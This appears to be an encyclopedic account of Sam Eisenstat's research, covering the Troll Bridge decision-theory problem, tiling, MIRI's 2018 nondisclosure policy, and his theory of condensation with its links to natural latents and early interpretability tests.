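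1. Suppose that PA proves "crossing yields −10", and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. Given how the agent works, it crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields +10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which means it has proved that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check that the agent found its proof and acted on it, so it proves that the agent does cross. Hence PA is inconsistent.
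4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if PA proves "crossing yields −10", then crossing yields −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "crossing yields −10".

The agent finds this proof, along with an easy proof that staying yields 0, and stays.

Demski objected to the agent's reasoning, not its decision. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and it is instead certain of disaster. As in the 2015 counterexample, it also reasons as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compared this to a standard problem for evidential decision theory, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Under evidential decision theory, people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would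 be a sign that they have the lesion. Similarly, the agent treats crossing as a sign that its logic is inconsistent.

A second version makes the decision itself look wrong. The agent now assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross at once if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

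Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have expected to gain by crossing, so the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

The proof works for almost any payoffs. If the explosion lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.000001 and the agent thought its logic 99 percent likely to be sound, crossing should be worth about 9.9. The agent still refuses, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

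Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help. If the agent sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too, and a similar proof works. Demski also reported, without proving it, that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. An agent that learns by trial and error without using logic can escape this problem if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing.

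The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs, but at the bridge it makes a different bad proof possible. Demski was reluctant to give up the rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

One commenter pointed out that the first proof depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crosses whenever it finds no useful proof, crossing no longer implies that it proved anything, and step 2 fails. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. He also thought a different troll could restore the problem by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control the consistency of arithmetic, but it still rejects the bridge by a circular argument.

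Other commenters thought the agent was right not to cross. They argued that it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. So if it crosses, the bridge explodes. Demski answered with a chess example in which this way of judging a move seems wrong. A player sees that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in four moves. But sacrificing a queen is usually a beginner's mistake, so the player concludes that anyone who makes this move will bungle the rest, and decides against it.

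After a long exchange, Demski conceded part of the argument. Players who know their skill varies from day to day can reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign that they will play badly. But the inference is circular if the move looks foolish only because they expect to play badly after it, and they expect to play badly only because the move looks foolish. Demski accepted that the agent that demands proof might be making the reasonable inference, and based his argument on the agent that uses probabilities instead. That agent could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing foolish. This seems the stronger argument, since refusing a likely gain of 10 to avoid a trivial loss is hard to defend as caution.

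Another commenter proposed letting the agent stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, or erase the proof and go back to its earlier beliefs. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs were still poor. An agent that had erased a discovery might also infer from the erasure what it had found.

### Ways across the bridge

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski described how his and Eisenstat's views had developed. Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any theory in which the imagined results of an action can differ from what one would infer on learning that it had happened. Demski resisted for a long time because nobody could say which imagined results were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think a theory had to specify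 them. The axioms of probability require beliefs to fit together without settling what those beliefs should be, and a theory of counterfactuals could do the same. On this view, the agent at the bridge may still expect +10 from crossing even after it proves that crossing yields −10, so the argument that it won't cross fails.

Demski thought this gave the agent too much freedom. He argued that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Eisenstat eventually accepted the argument.

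Eisenstat and Demski had also disagreed about learning in Newcomb's problem. In Demski's version, the small box holds $1 and the big one holds $10 or nothing. An agent that considers only physical causes believes that taking both boxes always brings an extra dollar. If it takes only the big box as an experiment and finds $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what would have happened, so nothing corrects this belief. Demski considered this a failure to learn. Eisenstat argued at one point that the belief could be reasonable, because the agent might suspect that the predictor rewards only experiments.

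Demski's proposed solution combines the two views. The agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones in the situations it actually meets, but they may differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both +10. The troll's argument starts from the assumption that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation drops, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10, so the agent may cross because crossing looks good. The troll leaves the bridge alone because that is a sensible reason to cross, and the argument doesn't reach its conclusion. Outside the argument, the two expectations still agree, and nobody can exploit the agent. Demski had not built an agent that works this way, and listed how to do so as an open problem.

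A simpler solution is to let the agent disbelieve proofs, including a proof that the bridge will explode. Demski found this interesting but unprincipled, because there is otherwise every reason to believe what one has proved.

### Trusting a future self

Eisenstat also worked on tiling, the problem of designing an agent that would choose to keep its way of making decisions if it could change it. Löb's theorem makes this hard for agents that rely on proof, because they can't prove in general that everything a successor with the same logic proves is true. Eisenstat proved a tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction. MIRI called it perhaps its most significant public result of 2018 on "robust delegation", the problem of building a successor one can trust, but rated the year's progress in that area as limited.

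In Eisenstat's setting, an agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and its payoff depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. It could let another program make its next few choices. The theorem is that the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by following any fast program that ignores the agent's surroundings. For a single step, this holds because the agent already picks whichever choice it expects to be better. The proof then extends the result one step at a time, using the fact that a logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs.

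The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps. The colleague who wrote it up compared a longer plan to swimming towards an island that keeps receding. A swimmer who never stopped would reach it, but one who isn't sure of continuing at every stroke may reasonably stay ashore.

The setting also avoids the hardest question by giving the agent a formula for the payoff of every sequence, including those it never chooses. Such an agent learns to cross Troll Bridge, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski noted that an agent on its own would not normally get feedback about the choices it rejected, but thought a human supervisor might supply some. He later returned to tiling with two other co-authors, Hsia and Rapoport, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which sketches results for several kinds of agents that maximise expected utility.

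### Teaching and unpublished work

MIRI researchers also taught and supervised newcomers. In the summer of 2018, MIRI helped run the AI Summer Fellows Program, which drew more than 170 applications for 30 places. It also took on six interns, who worked largely on tiling. In its account of that summer, MIRI didn't name the researchers who taught or supervised. In August 2019, mathematicians and programmers could spend several days doing research with MIRI staff at a retreat, according to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*. Eisenstat may have taken part in either year, but any teaching he did or talks he gave in this period are undocumented.

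In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most new results inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This makes his later research hard to follow. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that MIRI was in a hurry and that writing for outsiders took time. He also feared that a better theory of how to direct an AI system might help others build more powerful ones. Researchers who worried about this had been holding back ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

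Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Outsiders would have less to build on and could offer less criticism, and donors and potential recruits would find the work harder to judge. The policy came with a new programme of software experiments, but MIRI continued its agent foundations research and still released some of it.

Eisenstat's best-documented results from his time at MIRI had all taken shape by the end of 2018. The long posts on Troll Bridge and counterfactuals came later, but the Troll Bridge post explained a problem already in circulation, and the counterfactuals post set out Demski's proposals. The counterfactuals post does show that Eisenstat was still discussing the subject with his colleagues and had changed his mind about it. The lack of new theorems under his name after 2018 may mean that he found few, or that MIRI kept them private.

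## Independent research and the theory of condensation, since 2024

In 2024 MIRI turned from research to policy work and public communication. The institute had come to doubt that researchers could make advanced AI safe in time, and it hoped to persuade governments to halt development. Its agent foundations team left at the end of June. Eisenstat continued his theoretical research, and in 2025 he published *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts*, a mathematical account of how a reasoner should divide what it knows into concepts.

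### Funding, position and talks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for large donors, recommended $103,000 for "Eisenstat Research Directions" in 2024 and $593,000 for "Eisenstat Research Program" in 2025. The receiving charities were MIRI and Ashgro, a nonprofit that handles administration for AI safety projects. Charities can accept money for outside projects, so MIRI's role doesn't show that Eisenstat stayed on its staff. MIRI's biography of him is in the present tense but undated. In his survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), he names no employer and asks people who work seriously on the problems to contact him. He is probably best described now as an independent researcher.

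Eisenstat lists the ODYSSEY 2025 conference as the venue of the condensation paper. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) describes it as the second conference in the ILIAD series on AI alignment, planned for late August 2025 in Berkeley. It is unclear whether Eisenstat spoke there. He gave a recorded talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, on 2 September 2026 (Eisenstat, 2026). The date and subject suggest that the talk was part of IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a week-long workshop at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles on how to explain what neural networks do, which the mathematician Terence Tao closed two days later with *Reflections on the workshop* (Tao, 2026).

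In this period Eisenstat also co-wrote *Factored space models*, a paper on causality between levels of abstraction, with Garrabrant and four others. Shallow Review's survey of the field, *Natural abstractions*, lists the paper alongside condensation and estimates that one to ten people work full-time in the area.

### Reading only what a question needs

People can learn language from each other, and different neural networks learn partly similar representations of the same things. In the 2026 talk, Eisenstat said he wanted to know what about the world and our ways of representing it makes this possible. His answer starts with a change to information theory.

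In Claude Shannon's theory, entropy is the minimum average length, in bits, of a record from which the reader can recover everything. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four equally likely words has 2. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) gives the example of a woman who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most of them are starlings, she can save ink by naming the species only when it isn't a starling. But efficient codes tend to mix everything together, so if she later wants to look up a single visit, she may have to decode the whole diary.

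Condensation instead measures how much one has to read to answer a question. Demski compares it to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The measure includes only the amount of text fetched, not the shelf space used or the clerk's thinking. Material on differential equations should go in one notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because copying it into the notebooks on those two subjects would make the clerk fetch it twice whenever a visitor asked about both. In a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026), he calls the resulting property "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

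The paper states this in terms of random variables. The questions become "given variables". Eisenstat avoids calling them observations, because anyone who has divided the world into variables has already imposed some concepts on it. The notebooks become latent variables, quantities that the reasoner posits to organise the given ones. Each latent variable contributes to a set of given variables, and the latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. A latent that contributes to every given variable holds what they all have in common, such as the unknown bias of a repeatedly tossed coin, while one that contributes to only one variable holds the leftover detail, such as the result of a single toss.

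### An example in bits

Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each chosen independently and with equal odds from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Each word alone has an entropy of 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Two words together have 3 bits and all three have 4, because the shared topic counts only once.

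The table shows how many bits one has to read with each of four ways of storing the words. The first is a single compressed file, as in Shannon's theory, and the other three come from Kirchner's post.

| Way of storing the words | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged 1, 2 and 3, plus one bit per word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
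| Topic tagged only 2 and 3, with word 1 stored in full | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| *Lowest possible* | *2* | *3* | *4* |

The single file is efficient only for someone who wants everything. Separate storage is efficient for one word but repeats the topic for every further word. Only the third arrangement treats the topic as a concept about all three words, and only it reaches the minimum for every question. The last arrangement contains the right concept but gives it the wrong tags, so a reader who asks about words 1 and 2 gets the topic twice.

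Adding up the entropies of the latents in this way gives what Eisenstat calls the simple score. It can be too harsh. Suppose the topic has its own notebook, but the notebook for word 1 also spells out the whole word. The simple score for word 1 is then 1 + 2 = 3 bits. But the clerk always fetches the topic notebook as well, and anyone who knows the topic needs only 1 more bit to identify the word. The paper's main measure, the conditioned score, therefore counts only what each latent adds to the latents with wider tags. If B is the set of questions asked, and Y_A is the latent that contributes to exactly the variables in A, then:

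```
score(B)  =  sum of H(Y_A | all latents whose tags include A and more),
             over every A that overlaps B

score(B)  ≥  H(X_B)
```

Here H is entropy, the bar means "given", and X_B stands for the answers to the questions in B. The lower bound holds because the latents the clerk fetches determine the answers, so they must contain at least as much information. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals the lower bound for every set of questions. A perfect condensation is the best possible whichever questions are most common, so the theory needs no assumptions about how often people ask each one.

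### Why two good condensations must agree

The central result is that two people who condense the same variables perfectly must end up with matching concepts. Suppose Ann and Ben each condense the three words perfectly, without seeing each other's work.

1. Ann's latents tagged 1 determine word 1, and because her score is perfect they contain no more information than the word does. So the word also determines them. Anything she has tagged with both 1 and 2 can therefore be worked out from word 1 alone, and in the same way from word 2 alone.
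2. Ben's latents tagged 1 determine word 1, and those tagged 2 determine word 2. So each of these two collections determines whatever Ann has tagged with both.
3. Ben's score is perfect too, so he never reads the same information twice. Given the latents that carry both tags, the rest of one collection reveals nothing about the rest of the other.
4. If both collections determine something, the latents they share must already determine it. So what Ben has tagged with both 1 and 2 determines what Ann has tagged with both. The same argument works in the other direction.

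*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that the general theorem compares each latent together with all those that have wider tags. Individual latents may differ. For example, Ann might store one bit for word 1, while Ben stores the whole word. Ben's version repeats the topic, which Ann's leaves out, so her bit alone doesn't determine his word. But both also have the topic, and given the topic, either version determines the other.

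Perfect condensations are rare because every latent must be recoverable from any single variable to which it contributes. Some sets of variables have no perfect condensation. One example consists of two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no two can share a latent. Without shared latents, answering a question about all three takes 3 bits. The lower bound is 2 bits, since any two of the variables determine the third. Demski notes that in cases like this even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

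The paper also has a theorem for imperfect condensations. Information that Ann keeps in one latent may be spread across several neighbouring latents of Ben's, so the theorem allows a somewhat larger group of his latents and bounds how uncertain Ann's latent can be given that group. The bound is tight if certain groups of variables nearly determine Ann's latent and Ben's latents nearly satisfy the independence condition in step 3.

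Gillen and Chiang's example of a good but imperfect condensation uses 36 points on a plane, in four clusters of the same shape that form two groups. A typical image generator would compute all the points from a single list of random numbers, so answering a question about one point would require the whole list. A much better condensation has latents for the shape, for the centre of each group and for the centre of each cluster. It still isn't perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

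### Natural latents

Condensation is most closely related to the theory of natural latents, which John Wentworth developed with David Lorell. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different latent variables. It looks for conditions that guarantee one agent's latents are a function of the other's.

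The observed variables must be independent of each other given a natural latent, and the latent must be recoverable from any one of them. In the example with three words, the topic meets both conditions. Gillen and Chiang showed that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with the natural latent at the top, the observed variables at the bottom and nothing in between. If the natural latent is only approximate, the error at most doubles. They also derived the agreement theorem for exact natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

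Conversely, a good condensation gives a natural latent for any group of its variables. This natural latent consists of all the latents that contribute to more than one variable in the group. It is usually of a weaker kind, which one can recover from all the variables but one, though not necessarily from any single variable. The stronger kind requires nearly everything the variables share to be in latents that contribute to the whole group. The 36 points as a whole don't meet this condition, because points in the same cluster also share a centre that the other points don't. The main advantage of condensation over a single natural latent seems to be that it can keep such a centre as a separate concept.

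Eisenstat told Demski that he finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming that. Demski replied that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, apart from differences in how people write them down.

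### Demski's case and the readers' objections

Demski had wanted a general theory of data structures to go with the theory of algorithms, and condensation was the first thing he had seen that felt like progress towards one. The shortest program that produces some data can be incomprehensible, but a score based on how people use information rewards dividing it into meaningful parts. He suggested using the theory to find interpretable concepts inside neural networks, or to design networks whose structure is easier to understand.

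A reader objected that the theory has little to do with concepts if the best arrangement is one notebook per question. The reply was that this usually isn't the best arrangement. In the table above, storing two words separately takes 4 bits, when 3 would be enough.

However, the reply depends on visitors being able to ask several questions at once. If they could ask only one, separate storage would be perfect. Demski admits that this rule is hard to justify except by its results. "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as a single question, and a clever clerk might choose notebooks by a better method than matching tags. But if the clerk can choose freely, the best plan is to write out the answer to every possible question and fetch only the one requested. Demski suggests also penalizing the use of shelf space, so that sharing information between answers becomes worthwhile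 again. That would be a different theory, and nobody has shown that its concepts would agree in the same way.

Another reader doubted that the theory could help with interpretability, because different AI systems might organise information differently, it might be too hard to prove anything useful about them, and a system built to be interpretable might not be competitive. The reply was that Eisenstat had proved that different minds share concepts under some conditions, and that his framework gives researchers a way to prove more. The reader then asked how strong this evidence was, and complained that mathematical theories of alignment often rest on questionable assumptions and leave out the computation required. Demski acknowledges that condensation leaves this out. It defines what counts as a good set of concepts but gives no method for finding one.

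Harwood (2026) wrote *Condensation*, a long guide to the paper's definitions, in November 2026 after several people said they found the paper hard to read.

### Relaxing the conditions

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat tries to extend the agreement theorem to more realistic data. He defines an "almost perfect condensation", which has a limited number of latents. Each latent no longer has to be recoverable from a single variable, but any large enough selection of the variables it contributes to must nearly determine it. The latents must also come close to the independence described in step 3.

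His example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, usually of different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums together reveal it. If two almost perfect condensations of the same data have latents whose tags differ enough, their latents should match one to one. Without the condition on tags, a small group of latents in each condensation still determines any latent in the other. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but he hasn't yet published a full statement, and he would like less artificial examples.

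He wants still weaker conditions because the concepts that describe a picture are not always cleanly separate. For example, one latent might describe the rough shape and position of a tree, and another might describe one of its branches. An observer can work out the tree's rough shape without looking at the branch if the branch is small, but not if it is large.

A random walk, which moves up or down by chance at each step, has structure at every scale. One can describe it by its position at a point near the middle, then at a point within each half, and so on. Someone who chose different points would get latents that don't match these one to one, but for each latent in the first description, a few in the second would nearly determine it. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement possible. He also wants to know what his theorem implies about the different ways physicists simplify a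 magnet near its critical temperature, where it too has structure at every scale.

He also asked how the new conditions relate to the original score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026), a reply from the Iliad research fellowship, shows that a condensation with a score close to the minimum meets all the new conditions except the limit on the number of latents. Eisenstat commented on a draft. The reverse doesn't hold in general, as the dice example shows. To answer a question about a single sum, the clerk has to fetch everything about the biases of two dice, which is far more information than the sum contains.

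### First tests on neural networks

Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from language models, including sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

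On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of 50,000 children's stories, where its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a". On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suspects that word position was the wrong way to divide such text into variables, a choice the theory leaves to the user.

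The older method did better on a test in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, was given five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Limited to four features, the autoencoder used each to recognise a single word, so usually none of them was active. The older method divided the 50 words into broad groups and captured more of the information.

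These results suggest that the score can distinguish useful features from useless ones, but they don't test whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they learn the same concepts with the same tags.
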